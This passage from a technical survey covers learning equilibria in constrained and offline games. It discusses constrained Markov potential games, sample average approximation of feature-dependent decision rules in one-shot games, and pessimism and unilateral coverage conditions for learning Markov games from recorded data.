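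These conditions guarantee that at least one of the outer policies is an ε-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium in expectation, but the theorem doesn't identify which one. The players may also exceed the limit while solving an outer problem, since they start lowering the cost only after it has become too high. They still need some coordination, because they must all run the same algorithm and, at the end of each outer problem, pick the same intermediate step at random. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that running the same algorithm may count as implicit coordination.

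Constraints seem to multiply the number of samples by 1/ε², from order 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε⁷ for independent learners and from 1/ε³ to 1/ε⁵ for players who take turns. Whether this gap is necessary is an open question. Alatur and colleagues' bound for players with a simulator does not have the gap, since it is of order 1/ε³, the same as for players who take turns without constraints.

### How the guarantees compare

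In this table, ε is the permitted gain from deviating, and the rates omit logarithmic factors and most other quantities.

| Source | Game and limits | Equilibrium | Feedback | Rate | Limits during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddux and Kamgarpour | Repeated one-shot game; limits on own actions | Coarse correlated | Own noisy reward and constraint values, others' actions | Average regret and excess of order γ/√T, plus √(log K/T) for regret | Broken at first; average excess goes to zero if γ grows slowly |
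| Meng and colleagues | Changing one-shot game with convex costs; common limits | Nash if the game becomes strongly monotone | Own costs and gradients, neighbours' multipliers | Sublinear regret and net violation | Net total only |
| Ding and colleagues | Two-player zero-sum Markov game; limit on summed costs | Regret measured against a Nash equilibrium | Own states, full reward and cost functions after each episode | Average regret and net violation of order 1/√T | Net total only |
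| Alatur and colleagues, simulator | Markov potential game; common limit | Nash | Any transition on request | H⁸/(ε³ζ²) samples | Hold for policies played, with high probability |
| Alatur and colleagues, safe exploration | Markov potential game; common limit | Nash | Play in turns | H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²) samples | Hold, with high probability |
| Das and Eksin | Markov α-potential game; common limits | Nash, for ε above 4α | Simulator and a single-player solver | Polynomial | Hold for every policy adopted |
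| Jordan and colleagues | Markov potential game; one common cost | Nash, in expectation | Shared state; own actions, rewards and costs | 1/ε⁷ samples | May be broken between outer steps |

None of the Markov-game results in the table covers limits on each player's costs when those costs depend on everyone's actions. The result with the strongest protection during learning also has the strictest requirements, because the players must start with a feasible policy and take turns.

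*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) reduces the information that players need, but only in games without constraints. It considers any number of players whose states move independently, as in the games of Ding and colleagues. Each player sees only its own state, action and reward, and updates its policy after every step. Average regret against any fixed policy falls as 1/√T, so play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. A limit on a player's own long-run cost would add one linear inequality to its set of occupancy measures, but the player would have to satisfy it before knowing its transition probabilities. If the players shared a limit, each player's set would also depend on what the others do.

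*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) bounds a stronger quantity, Nash regret, for α-potential games. Nash regret is the most that any player could gain by changing its policy in a round, averaged over all rounds. If it is small, the players' policies are close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. When players hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, Nash regret falls as T^(−1/4), down to a floor that depends on α and other errors. When they update after every step, it falls as T^(−2/15), so a tenfold reduction takes about 32 million times as many steps. Among the closely related results in the paper's comparison, only the method of Jordan and colleagues handles constraints.

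## Convergence proofs for one-shot games learned from a fixed dataset

Huang and Hu study one-shot games in which each player's constraint depends only on its own decisions. They prove that, as the dataset grows without end, the rules players compute from it get close to the ones they would choose if they knew the true probabilities. Parts of the proof also apply to finite datasets.

### Choosing a rule instead of a decision

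Bertsimas and Koduri (2022) point out in *Data-Driven Optimization* that a player who forecasts the unknown quantity Y, such as demand, from the features X and plans for that forecast ignores the uncertainty in Y. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 0 or 100 units, and each unit costs 2 to make and sells for 10. Making 50 units, the forecast, earns 150 on average, while making 100 earns 300.

Decision functions avoid this problem. Huang and Hu build them as combinations of d fixed continuous functions,

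zᵢ(x) = aᵢ₁φ₁(x) + … + aᵢdφd(x).

The basis functions φ might be 1, x and x². Player i chooses only the coefficients aᵢ, a vector of length at most R, to minimise

E[ Jᵢ(zᵢ(X), z₋ᵢ(X); Yᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖aᵢ‖², subject to E[ hᵢ(zᵢ(X); Yᵢ) ] ≤ 0.

J is the player's loss, or negative reward, and h is its cost minus its limit. The term with λ, called regularisation, discourages large coefficients. It changes the game slightly, so at an equilibrium of the regularised game, a player could still reduce its original loss by up to λR²/2, which is 0.00005 for λ = 0.0001 and R = 1.

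For example, suppose two manufacturers buy the same raw material, whose unit price equals their combined output. The product sells for 3 on average in the quiet season and 6 in the busy season, and the seasons are equally common. Each manufacturer's water permit limits its expected output to 1.2 units. Let x be 0 in the quiet season and 1 in the busy season, so the basis functions 1 and x can represent every rule. Without the permit limits, each manufacturer would make 1 unit in the quiet season and 2 in the busy season, for an average of 1.5. With the limits, each makes 0.7 and 1.7 units in equilibrium, or aᵢ = (0.7, 1), if λ is negligible.

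### Solving the game on the records

With sample average approximation, the manufacturers replace both expectations above with averages over n independent records. Suppose 45 of 100 records come from the busy season and the average prices in the records match the true averages. The manufacturers then compute outputs of 0.75 and 1.75, which average 1.2 over the records. The true expected output is 1.25, so both manufacturers exceed their permits.

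To find the equilibrium, Huang and Hu collect the gradient of each player's loss with respect to its own coefficients into one vector F(a), called the pseudo-gradient. In the example, player 1's part is the average of (2z₁(x) + z₂(x) − y) times (1, x), plus λa₁. The solution a* satisfies a variational inequality:

⟨F(a*), a − a*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible a.

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The condition means that, to first order, no player can reduce its loss by moving its coefficients towards a feasible alternative.

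Huang and Hu solve the inequality with the extragradient method. It takes a trial step against F from the current coefficients, evaluates F at the trial point, and uses that value to take the actual step from the original coefficients. After each step, it moves to the nearest feasible point. The trial step prevents the circling that plain gradient steps can produce in games.

### What each assumption is for

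- Compactness: the features and the unknown quantities lie in closed, bounded sets. Together with the bound R, this keeps decisions, gradients and costs bounded, so a few extreme records can't dominate an average.
- Smoothness: each loss has a continuous derivative in the player's own decision. The derivatives and constraint costs are also Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by at most a constant L times the change in the decisions. Checking a fine grid of coefficients is then enough to control the points between them.
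- Monotonicity: for any decisions u and v, ⟨F(u) − F(v), u − v⟩ ≥ 0. With regularisation, this ensures that exactly one solution exists. It also makes each player's loss convex in its own decision, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game.
- Convex constraint costs: these make the feasible set convex, so every point has a single nearest feasible point.
- Strict feasibility: each player has some rule whose expected cost is at least a fixed amount ε_h below its limit. Since no player's cost depends on the others, this is the same as the strong Slater condition.

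Strict feasibility matters because sampling error could otherwise leave no feasible rule. Suppose the constraint is E[h] ≤ 0 with h = z² + Y, where Y is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Only z = 0 satisfies this constraint. If the recorded values of Y average more than zero, no z satisfies the constraint estimated from the records. This happens about half the time, even with many records.

The motivating example in Huang and Hu doesn't quite meet the smoothness condition. Its manufacturers earn revenue on the smaller of output and demand, so the derivative of their loss jumps where output equals demand. A smoothed version would meet the condition.

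### From one rule to every rule

The proof starts with coefficients fixed before anyone looks at the data. If a quantity always lies between −M and M, its average over n records differs from its expectation by more than ε with probability at most

2 exp(−nε²/(3M²)).

Huang and Hu take this bound from large deviations theory, which concerns the probability of unusually large errors. They state it only for ε below an unspecified threshold. Because the quantities are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality gives a slightly stronger bound for every ε.

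The proof must show that the estimates for all rules are accurate at once, because the method chooses its coefficients using the same records that produce those estimates. A rule may look best partly because its sampling error is favourable, and a bound for fixed coefficients doesn't account for this selection.

To achieve this, Huang and Hu place a grid over the coefficients, fine enough that every point is within ν = ε/(4L) of a grid point. Moving to the nearest grid point changes the true value and the average by at most ε/4 each, so sampling error may use the remaining ε/2. With N players, the grid has about

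K = (4LR√(Nd)/ε)^(Nd)

points. Adding up the probabilities of a large error at each of them gives these bounds on the chance of an error above ε anywhere:

- for the pseudo-gradient, 2NdK exp(−nε²/(12NdM²))
- for the constraints, 2NK exp(−nε²/(12M²))

The first exponent has an extra Nd because the pseudo-gradient has Nd entries, and the error in each must be at most 1/√(Nd) of the total error.

If every constraint average is within ε of its true value, the empirical feasible set includes every rule whose true expected cost is at least ε below the limit and excludes every rule whose true expected cost exceeds the limit by more than ε. Wang and Ahmed (2007), in *Sample Average Approximation of Expected Value Constrained Stochastic Programs*, had proved the same result for a single decision-maker without requiring convexity. They did not show that the solutions converge.

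### How many records the bounds demand

Take two players with three basis functions each, R = L = M = 1, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. The grid has about 885 billion points. The first bound requires about 240,000 records for the pseudo-gradient, and the second about 38,000 for the constraints. (Each may fail 5% of the time, so the guarantee that both hold is only 90%.)

The numbers are no larger because they depend on the grid size only through its logarithm, which is about 27.5 and grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients Nd. The number of records needed therefore grows roughly as Nd/ε² for the constraints and (Nd)²/ε² for the pseudo-gradient. With six basis functions per player instead of three, the requirements rise to about 940,000 and 76,000.

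The number of coefficients in a polynomial grows quickly with its degree. With five features, there are 21 monomials of degree at most 2 and 56 of degree at most 3. The portfolio simulation of Huang and Hu has about 500 coefficients. The same formula would require two billion records for that many coefficients, but their largest training set has 2,000.

Huang and Hu define M for the derivative of the loss with respect to the decision, but the pseudo-gradient multiplies that derivative by the basis functions, so M may also need to be larger. If a feature reaches 10 and the basis includes its square, M may have to be 100 times larger, and the number of records 10,000 times larger. Rescaling the features to lie between −1 and 1 avoids this.

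Some of the data requirement comes from the method of proof. Each player's constraint depends on only its own d coefficients, so a separate grid for each player is enough, which reduces the requirement from 38,000 records to about 20,500. For convex problems with a single decision-maker, *Metric Entropy-Free Sample Complexity Bounds for Sample Average Approximation* (2024) avoids the grid. In the strongly convex case, it relies on stability, meaning that replacing one record moves the solution only a little on average.

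### From accurate averages to an accurate equilibrium

Huang and Hu let the permitted error shrink in proportion to n^(−α) as the dataset size n grows, with α between 0 and ½. At α = ¼, for example, the permitted error halves when the dataset grows sixteenfold, and the probability of exceeding it falls roughly as exp(−C√n) for some constant C. These probabilities have a finite sum over all dataset sizes, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the error exceeds its permitted level at only finitely many sizes with probability 1, though nobody can tell from the data when the last of these has passed.

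The remaining step uses degree theory, which generalises a fact about continuous functions on a line. If such a function is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it has a zero between them. After a continuous change too small to alter the signs at the ends, the function still has a zero in the interval. In higher dimensions, the degree is an integer that gives a signed count of the zeros in a region, so a nonzero degree guarantees a zero inside. The degree stays the same when a map changes continuously, as long as no zero crosses the boundary.

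Huang and Hu apply this to the normal map, which takes a point v to

F(P(v)) + v − P(v),

where P(v) is the feasible point nearest to v. At a zero of this map, P(v) solves the variational inequality. The argument then has four steps:

1. Around the true solution, the normal map has degree 1. To prove this, they deform it into the map v − v*, where v* is its zero. Strong monotonicity stops any other zero from appearing on the boundary of a small region during the deformation.
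2. On the boundary of that region, the length of the map's value is at least some positive δ.
3. With enough records, the empirical normal map differs from the true one by less than δ throughout the region. Its pseudo-gradient is close to the true one, and its nearest feasible points are too, because the feasible sets converge.
4. The empirical map therefore also has degree 1 and a zero in the region. Since the empirical game has only one solution, this zero corresponds to the learned rule.

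The region can be as small as one likes. The learned coefficients therefore converge to the true ones with probability 1.

### Guarantees for a finite dataset

Huang and Hu prove neither a regret bound nor a rate at which the learned coefficients approach the equilibrium, but their results imply a bound on what players can gain by deviating. Suppose that every pseudo-gradient average is within ε of its true value. Because player i's loss is convex, switching from the learned aᵢ to an alternative bᵢ reduces its regularised loss by at most ⟨Fᵢ(a), aᵢ − bᵢ⟩, where Fᵢ is player i's part of the true pseudo-gradient. The variational inequality ensures that the same quantity, computed from the records, is zero or negative for every bᵢ that meets the empirical limit. The true gain is therefore at most ε times the distance between aᵢ and bᵢ, and so at most 2Rε.

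With the 240,000 records above, no player can gain more than 0.2 by such a deviation. If the constraint averages are also accurate, this bound applies to every deviation whose true expected cost is at least 0.1 below the limit.

A rate for the coefficients follows from a similar argument. Test the learned and true solutions in each other's variational inequality, after moving each to a nearby point that is feasible there, and add the results. The distance between the solutions is then at most

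e/λ + √(2Gδ/λ).

Here e is the error in the pseudo-gradient at the true equilibrium, G bounds the length of the pseudo-gradients, and δ is the distance either solution must move to become feasible in the other problem. Strict feasibility and convexity keep δ proportional to the constraint error. The first term therefore shrinks as 1/√n and the second, up to logarithmic factors, as n^(−1/4), so halving the second requires about 16 times as many records. This argument also proves convergence without degree theory.

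The bound is weak when λ is small. At λ = 0.0001, the first term is below 0.1 only if the pseudo-gradient error is below 0.00001. If the players' losses make the game strongly monotone without regularisation, with a constant larger than λ, that constant can replace λ in the bound. For a related class of problems, *Convergence Analysis of Sample Average Approximation of Two-stage Stochastic Generalized Equations* (2018) proves convergence at an exponential rate.

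### Tightening the limit to make it hold

The manufacturers exceeded their permits because they used all the output that the records seemed to allow. If they had aimed for an average of 1.15 on the records instead of 1.2, they would have computed outputs of 0.70 and 1.70, and their true expected output would have been exactly 1.2.

If all the constraint averages are accurate to within ε, lowering the empirical limit by ε ensures that every rule that passes is feasible. This may exclude some feasible rules, but it keeps every rule whose true average is at least 2ε below the original limit. In the earlier numerical case, 38,000 records are enough for a margin of 0.1, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 173,000.

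A tighter limit may help every player in a game because it also restrains their competitors, though it can't improve the best result achievable by a decision-maker with no competitors. If the records are exactly right, each manufacturer earns 2.77 on average under the limit of 1.2 and 2.78 under 1.15, because lower combined output makes the raw material cheaper.

Wang and Ahmed regard their theoretical sample sizes as too conservative for practice and choose the margin by trial. They solve the problem on one sample, then estimate the solution's expected cost on a much larger independent sample. If the estimate isn't at least two standard errors below the limit, they lower the limit used in the first step and try again. They put the probability that an accepted solution is feasible at 97.7% or more. Repeated attempts weaken this guarantee, because each infeasible candidate could pass by chance.

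Testing takes far less data than learning because the rule is already fixed. By Hoeffding's inequality, if M = 1, about 740 fresh records are enough to check both players' constraints to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Players with a fixed dataset can set these records aside before learning. If they test several candidates on the same records, they need to allow for the number of tests.

### Records that cover every deviation

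In the model of Huang and Hu, the players' actions don't affect X or Y, and the formulas for J and h are known. Each record is therefore enough to calculate what every player would have earned, and what cost it would have incurred, under any combination of decisions. Even if no manufacturer has ever made 3 units, the dataset can be used to estimate the value of doing so, although the estimate may be poor. In a Markov game, actions affect which states the players reach, so the records may contain no information about states they never visited.

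This advantage disappears if actions influence the unknown quantities. Suppose heavy production lowers later prices because it makes customers expect discounts. Records from years of light production wouldn't reveal this. Huang and Hu's example includes an effect of total output on raw material prices, but the size of that effect is part of the known formula. For a single decision-maker whose choices affect Y, Bertsimas and Koduri propose recording past decisions and treating them as additional features, which can only work well if those decisions varied enough.

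### Richer sets of rules

The learned rules converge to an equilibrium among rules built from the chosen basis functions, so a player might still gain by using a rule outside that set. If the manufacturers can choose only a constant output, each makes 1.2 units every season and earns 2.52 on average. If one could vary its output by season, it would make 0.45 units in the quiet season and 1.95 in the busy one, keeping the same average output, and would earn 3.08 on average.

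Bertsimas and Koduri handle much richer sets of rules for a single decision-maker. They use a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity between two sets of features. The set of rules may be infinite-dimensional, but the best regularised rule is always a weighted sum of the similarities between the current features and the n recorded ones. The problem therefore has only n coefficients for each quantity to be decided.

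Their finite-sample bound relies on stability instead of a grid, so it doesn't grow with the number of basis functions. Suppose the loss is Lipschitz with constant 1, K(x, x) is at most 1, and the loss from deciding 0 is never more than 1. At λ = 0.1, about 430,000 records then ensure with 95% confidence that the rule's true expected loss is at most 0.1 above its average loss on the records. If the best rule is continuous and λ shrinks slowly enough as the data grow, for instance as n^(−1/3), the expected loss with a Gaussian kernel approaches the lowest that any rule can achieve. *Multistage Stochastic Optimization via Kernels* (Bertsimas and Villalobos Carballo, 2023) extends the kernel approach to decisions over several stages, again assuming that the decisions don't affect the uncertainty.

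Bertsimas and Koduri consider constraints that every decision must satisfy, not limits on an expected cost. They either add a penalty for violations or move an infeasible decision to the nearest feasible one. Their convergence proof covers the penalised problem, whose solution approaches that of the constrained problem only as the penalty grows. Huang and Hu leave games with rich kernel spaces to future work.

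### Learning from fresh samples

Stochastic approximation draws a new sample at each step and makes a small correction, instead of solving one large problem built from all the records. Franci and Grammatico treat this method and sample average approximation as the two main ways to handle unknown expectations in such games (*Stochastic generalized Nash equilibrium seeking in merely monotone games*, 2020).

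*Randomized Lagrangian Stochastic Approximation for Large-Scale Constrained Stochastic Nash Games* (Alizadeh, Jalilzadeh and Yousefian, 2023) presents a method for games with many constraints. Each step picks one constraint at random and updates its Lagrange multiplier. All players then move in the direction opposite to the sum of a noisy pseudo-gradient and the multiplier times the gradient of that constraint. After k steps, a weighted average of the decisions has an expected violation and a measure of distance from equilibrium that are both of order log(k)/√k. The losses are random, but the constraint functions are known exactly.

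Alizadeh and colleagues also allow a player's constraints to depend on the others' decisions. They state that the Nash equilibria are exactly the solutions of one variational inequality over the joint feasible set, which is true when each player's constraints involve only its own decision but false in general. Suppose two players each choose a decision xᵢ between 0 and 1 with loss (xᵢ − 1)²/2, so each wants its decision to be as close to 1 as possible, and only player 1 must keep x₁ + x₂ at or below 1. At the Nash equilibrium, player 2 chooses 1 and player 1 must choose 0. The variational inequality has the solution (½, ½) instead, from which player 2 would deviate. If the limit applies to both players, (½, ½) is an equilibrium, but so is every other pair of decisions that adds up to 1.

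Constraints that contain unknown expectations are harder to handle because the players can't compute the nearest feasible point. *First-order Methods for Stochastic Variational Inequality Problems with Function Constraints* (Boob, Deng and Khalafi, 2023) handles them using noisy estimates of the constraints and their gradients. After T samples, the expected constraint violation and the expected error in the variational inequality are both of order 1/√T.

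This result also applies to fixed datasets, because using each of n independent records only once is equivalent to drawing n fresh samples. The method of Boob and colleagues would therefore give errors of order 1/√n in expectation for the game of Huang and Hu, without a grid. Solving the whole empirical game reuses the same records, so the proof has to account for the dependence between the rule and the data.

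Existing methods for constraints shared by several players mostly assume that the constraints are linear or known. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions* (2025), the players of a strongly monotone game observe noisy gradients and noisy measurements of how far they are from satisfying shared linear equations. They update their decisions and the multipliers at different speeds. *Distributed Forward-Backward algorithms for stochastic generalized Nash equilibrium seeking* (2019) uses averages over a growing number of samples for the losses and assumes no uncertainty in the constraints.

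Huang and Hu don't cover shared constraints. Their convergence proof seems to extend to a shared constraint that is jointly convex in all the players' coefficients, because the proof needs a convex feasible set but not a separate set for each player. Their method would then find only the equilibrium at which all players have the same multiplier.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The closest successor is *Finite-sample guarantees for data-driven forward-backward operator methods* (Fabiani and Franci, 2025). It also starts from a fixed dataset, and it bounds the distance between an algorithm's output and a true Nash equilibrium, with high confidence and for any distribution of the data. The proof measures how much the output can change when one record is replaced. Under strong conditions on the game, the bound on this change doesn't depend on the number of iterations. Under weaker conditions it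 grows in proportion to the number of iterations, so running the algorithm longer can make the guarantee worse. Only the pseudo-gradient comes from data, though, and the constraints must be known.

Two papers learn strategies that depend on features, but in matrix games without expectation constraints. *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (2026) studies zero-sum games whose payoffs depend on features that the players see before each round, and learns from play. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates the payoffs, then trains a function from features to strategies by minimising the most that an opponent could gain, which is zero at equilibrium.

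*Stochastic Generalized Dynamic Games with Coupled Chance Constraints* (2025) studies games in which players share limits on the probability of a bad outcome. It replaces these limits with stricter expectation constraints and proves that suitable equilibria of the resulting game are approximate equilibria of the original.

Methods that use fresh samples have also improved. Xiao, Shanbhag and Xie (2026), in *Stochastic Linesearch Methods for Stochastic Variational Inequality Problems*, remove the need to know the Lipschitz constant L in advance. Their extragradient method tries large steps, shortens them when necessary, and periodically tries large ones again. For monotone problems, it needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to bring one standard measure of error below ε. Another measure, the residual, is zero exactly at a solution. *Computation of Strong Solutions to Stochastic Variational Inequalities*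 (2026) reduces the number of samples needed for a small expected residual from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, when the noise may grow with distance. At ε = 0.01, this is a reduction from 100 million samples to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Xiao and colleagues include expectation constraints in a problem with one decision-maker by treating the multipliers as additional variables. Boob and colleagues point out that, under this approach, the combined pseudo-gradient has no fixed Lipschitz constant unless the multipliers stay bounded. None of these papers from 2025 and 2026 gives a finite-sample guarantee for the full problem of Huang and Hu, in which several players learn feature-dependent rules and must estimate both their losses and their constraints from the same records.

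## What recorded data must contain before a sequential game can be learned from it

In Huang and Hu's one-shot games, every record gives information about every deviation. A log of a Markov game, however, shows only what followed the actions the players took. To recognise an equilibrium, a learner also has to know what would happen if a player acted differently. For example, if two transmitters have always taken turns, their log contains no slot in which both sent, so it can't show what would happen if either sent out of turn.

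Learning from recorded data is easier for a single decision-maker than for a player in a game. If the log covers an optimal policy, meaning that every state and action the policy would reach has a positive chance of being in the log, a single decision-maker can learn to do about as well as that policy by avoiding actions with few records. A player in a game can avoid such actions too, but it can't stop its opponent from taking them.

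### Two games with the same log

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show with a one-step example that covering an equilibrium isn't enough. The first player wants a high payoff and the second wants a low one. Each has two actions, and the two possible games differ in a single entry:

| First player's action | Second player's action | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the log? |
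|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose 1 in game 1 and for both to choose 2 in game 2. The log covers both equilibria and lacks only one deviation from each, but it would be the same whichever game produced it.

The equilibrium gap is the total that the two players could gain by deviating. Any policies a learner computes from this log have a gap of at least 0.25 in at least one of the games, however many records the log contains. If both players choose their actions by tossing fair coins, the gap is exactly 0.25 in each game.

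Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, independently found a similar example with three actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. Their log contains only the equilibria of two games, and the gap is at least 1 in one of them.

Both papers give the same remedy, which Cui and Du call unilateral concentration and later work calls unilateral coverage. The log must cover some equilibrium and every policy pair that differs from it in one player's policy. If both players have ten actions and the equilibrium is a single joint action, the log must cover 19 of the 100 joint actions, which make up one row and one column of the payoff table. If the players randomise over all their actions at equilibrium, as in matching pennies, it must cover every joint action. In a game with several states, a deviation may also lead to states that the players never visit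 at equilibrium, and the log must cover play in those states while the other player keeps to its equilibrium policy.

Cui and Du prove that this condition is sufficient in zero-sum Markov games, and that no weaker coverage condition is sufficient for all of them. The second result concerns the worst case, so a log that violates the condition may still be enough for a particular game.

### Pessimism

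An estimate based on few records may be much too high by chance, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions whose estimates are too high. Pessimism corrects for this by subtracting a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty when there are fewer records. In a zero-sum game, each player needs its own pessimistic estimate, because overestimates mislead the player maximizing the value and underestimates mislead the player minimizing it.

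The algorithm of Cui and Du starts at the last step of the game and works backwards:

1. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the log.
2. For each state and joint action, add the estimated reward to the average estimated value of the next state.
3. Subtract a penalty to get a low estimate, and add it to get a high one. In the basic version, the penalty is 4√(H²ι/n), where H is the number of steps, n the number of matching records and ι a logarithmic factor. Estimates outside the possible range move to its nearest end.
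4. In each state, solve the one-shot game given by the low estimates and keep the maximising player's strategy. Then solve the one given by the high estimates and keep the minimising player's strategy.
5. Use the values of these two games as the low and high values of the state, and move back one step.

When the data contain many copies of the table's three logged entries, the penalties on those entries are negligible. The missing entry gets a low estimate of 0 and a high estimate of 1, so the low estimates reproduce game 1 and the high estimates reproduce game 2. The first player therefore chooses 1, which guarantees it 0.25, and the second chooses 2, which concedes at most 0.75. The equilibrium gap is at most the difference between these two values, 0.5, which the learner can calculate without knowing which game it is in. If the data also come to include many copies of the missing entry,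 and it turns out to be 0, both sets of estimates approach game 1 and the difference shrinks towards zero.

The proof shows why unilateral coverage is the right condition. With high probability, the maximising player's learned strategy earns at least the low value against any opponent. The low value is below the equilibrium value by at most twice the expected sum of penalties when the maximising player uses its equilibrium strategy and the opponent uses the one computed in step 4. That pair of strategies is a unilateral deviation from equilibrium, so the penalties are small if the log covers it well. The same argument applies to the minimising player with the roles reversed.

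How well the log covers the deviations enters the bound as a number C, the largest ratio between how often a deviation would produce some state and joint action and how often the log contains it. With S states, A and B actions for the two players and n recorded episodes, the equilibrium gap is at most of order

√(C·S·A·B·H⁵/n),

up to logarithmic factors. A refined version bases its penalties on how much the next state's value varies, which replaces H⁵ with H³ once n is at least C·S·A·B·H⁴.

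For a game with three states, two actions per player, ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and C = 20, the basic version needs 96 million episodes to bring the gap below 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. The formula for the refined version gives 960,000 episodes, but its bound applies only from 2.4 million. In the worst case, any algorithm has a gap of order √(C·S·H³/n), so only the factor A·B might be avoidable.

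Zhong and colleagues extend pessimism to games with too many states to count, provided that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Their penalty is large where the features differ from those in the log. They bound the gap by a multiple of the total penalty along unilateral deviations, and prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a factor of about dH in general. In a game with one state and a deterministic equilibrium, the total penalty is proportional to 1/√(1 + n*), where n* is the number of records of the least-recorded joint action in the cross, so records outside the cross do not affect it.

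### Deviations that need only a few records

Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, show how much less data some games require. For each policy, their method finds the range of values that are consistent with the recorded data. It then calculates the most that any player might gain by deviating, subtracting the policy's lowest plausible value from the highest plausible value of each deviation. It picks the policy with the smallest such gain. The method covers Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria.

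In the paper's example, the first player maximises and the second minimises. (The paper's text reverses these roles.) The equilibrium payoff is 0.5. The first player's deviations would lower it to 0.25 and the second player's would raise it to 0.75, so each deviation leaves the deviating player 0.25 worse off. A learner needs only a rough estimate of a deviation's payoff to detect a loss this large, and can then concentrate on estimating the equilibrium accurately.

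Suppose half the records show the equilibrium and one in a thousand shows each deviation. For an accuracy of 0.01, the bound based on unilateral coverage requires on the order of 10 million records, while the bound of Zhang and colleagues requires about 20,000. This reduction depends on the deviations being clearly worse than the equilibrium. If they were nearly as good, the learner would have to estimate them accurately too.

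### More than two players

Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and a method that penalises each one separately adds up 100,000 errors when the players randomise. Cui and Du's *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* avoids this by attaching one penalty to the players' whole strategy in a state, because errors in separate estimates partly cancel when averaged. If n observations are split evenly among m quantities, each estimate has an error of order √(m/n), but their average has an error of order √(1/n).

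In two-player zero-sum games, this replaces the factor A·B with A + B, at the price of one more factor of H. For any number of players with conflicting or shared interests, the bound becomes

√(H⁴·S²·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)·C/n),

so the five players contribute a factor of 50 instead of 100,000. Unilateral coverage is therefore sufficient in general Markov games too. C itself can still be very large, though. If the log spreads evenly over the 100,000 joint actions and the equilibrium is a single one of them, C is 100,000. A log concentrated evenly on that joint action and its 45 unilateral deviations has a C of 46.

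The bound applies to the number of records, not computing time. In the worst case, the algorithm has to check every candidate strategy, which is unsurprising because finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a known game.

### A condition that refers to an unknown equilibrium

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that unilateral coverage is circular, because checking whether a log covers the deviations from an equilibrium requires knowing the equilibrium. The objection matters most to someone deciding in advance what to record. Once the data exist, the pessimistic algorithms can run without a value for C, and the difference between their high and low values bounds the gap whether or not unilateral coverage holds.

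Chen and Zhang replace the unknown equilibrium with a known reference policy, such as the one the players use now. The log must cover the reference policy and every change to it by a single player. To keep the players close to the reference, the method reduces each player's payoff by 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

which is zero when the player's policy π equals the reference π_ref and grows as they move apart. A player's best response then gives each action a probability proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(η × expected payoff). An action that the reference never uses stays unused, and if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no action's probability grows by more than a factor of e^η. The method needs no penalty for uncertainty. It fits the payoffs to the log and solves the resulting game.

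The bound on the gap falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The KL term makes each player's objective curved, so a small error in the estimated payoffs moves the policy only slightly away from the best one, where the objective is almost flat. An error of 0.01 in the payoffs therefore causes a loss on the order of 0.0001. This argument requires the players to randomise independently. For coarse correlated equilibria, which can be computed efficiently, the bound falls as 1/√n.

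The faster rate applies to the game with the KL term. A close guarantee for the original payoffs requires a large η, which greatly increases the bound. If the reference is a fair coin toss between two actions, a player at an equilibrium of the regularised game could still gain up to 0.69/η in the original game by changing strategy. Guaranteeing a gain of at most 0.1 requires an η of about 6.9. The bound contains the factor e^(ηm) for m players, which for two players is then about a million. The theorem also covers only one-step games.

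For sequential games, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, state a 1/n rate under the usual unilateral coverage. Their theorem requires

η ≤ 1/(4H²(1 + log(1/α)/η)),

where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. Multiplying out gives η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²). If the reference randomises anywhere, α is at most ½ and log(1/α) at least 0.69, but the right-hand side is never more than 0.25. Only a deterministic reference can satisfy the condition, and the KL term then forces the players to copy it exactly, which leaves nothing to learn. The rate may hold under a weaker condition, but the theorem as stated doesn't establish it.

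Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still use pessimism in *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage*, which studies one-step zero-sum games where each player has private information, such as a bidder's own valuation in an auction. The gap falls as 1/√n. Hiding information changes the equilibrium and therefore the deviations that the log has to cover. In one family of games with ten types per player, C is 40 when the types are private and 400 when everyone sees them, but with other logs C is larger when the types are private.

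### One decision-maker with a limit on expected cost

None of these games has cost limits. The theory of offline learning with such limits mostly concerns a single decision-maker. *Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) gives a bound for discounted problems that covers both the reward and the constraint.

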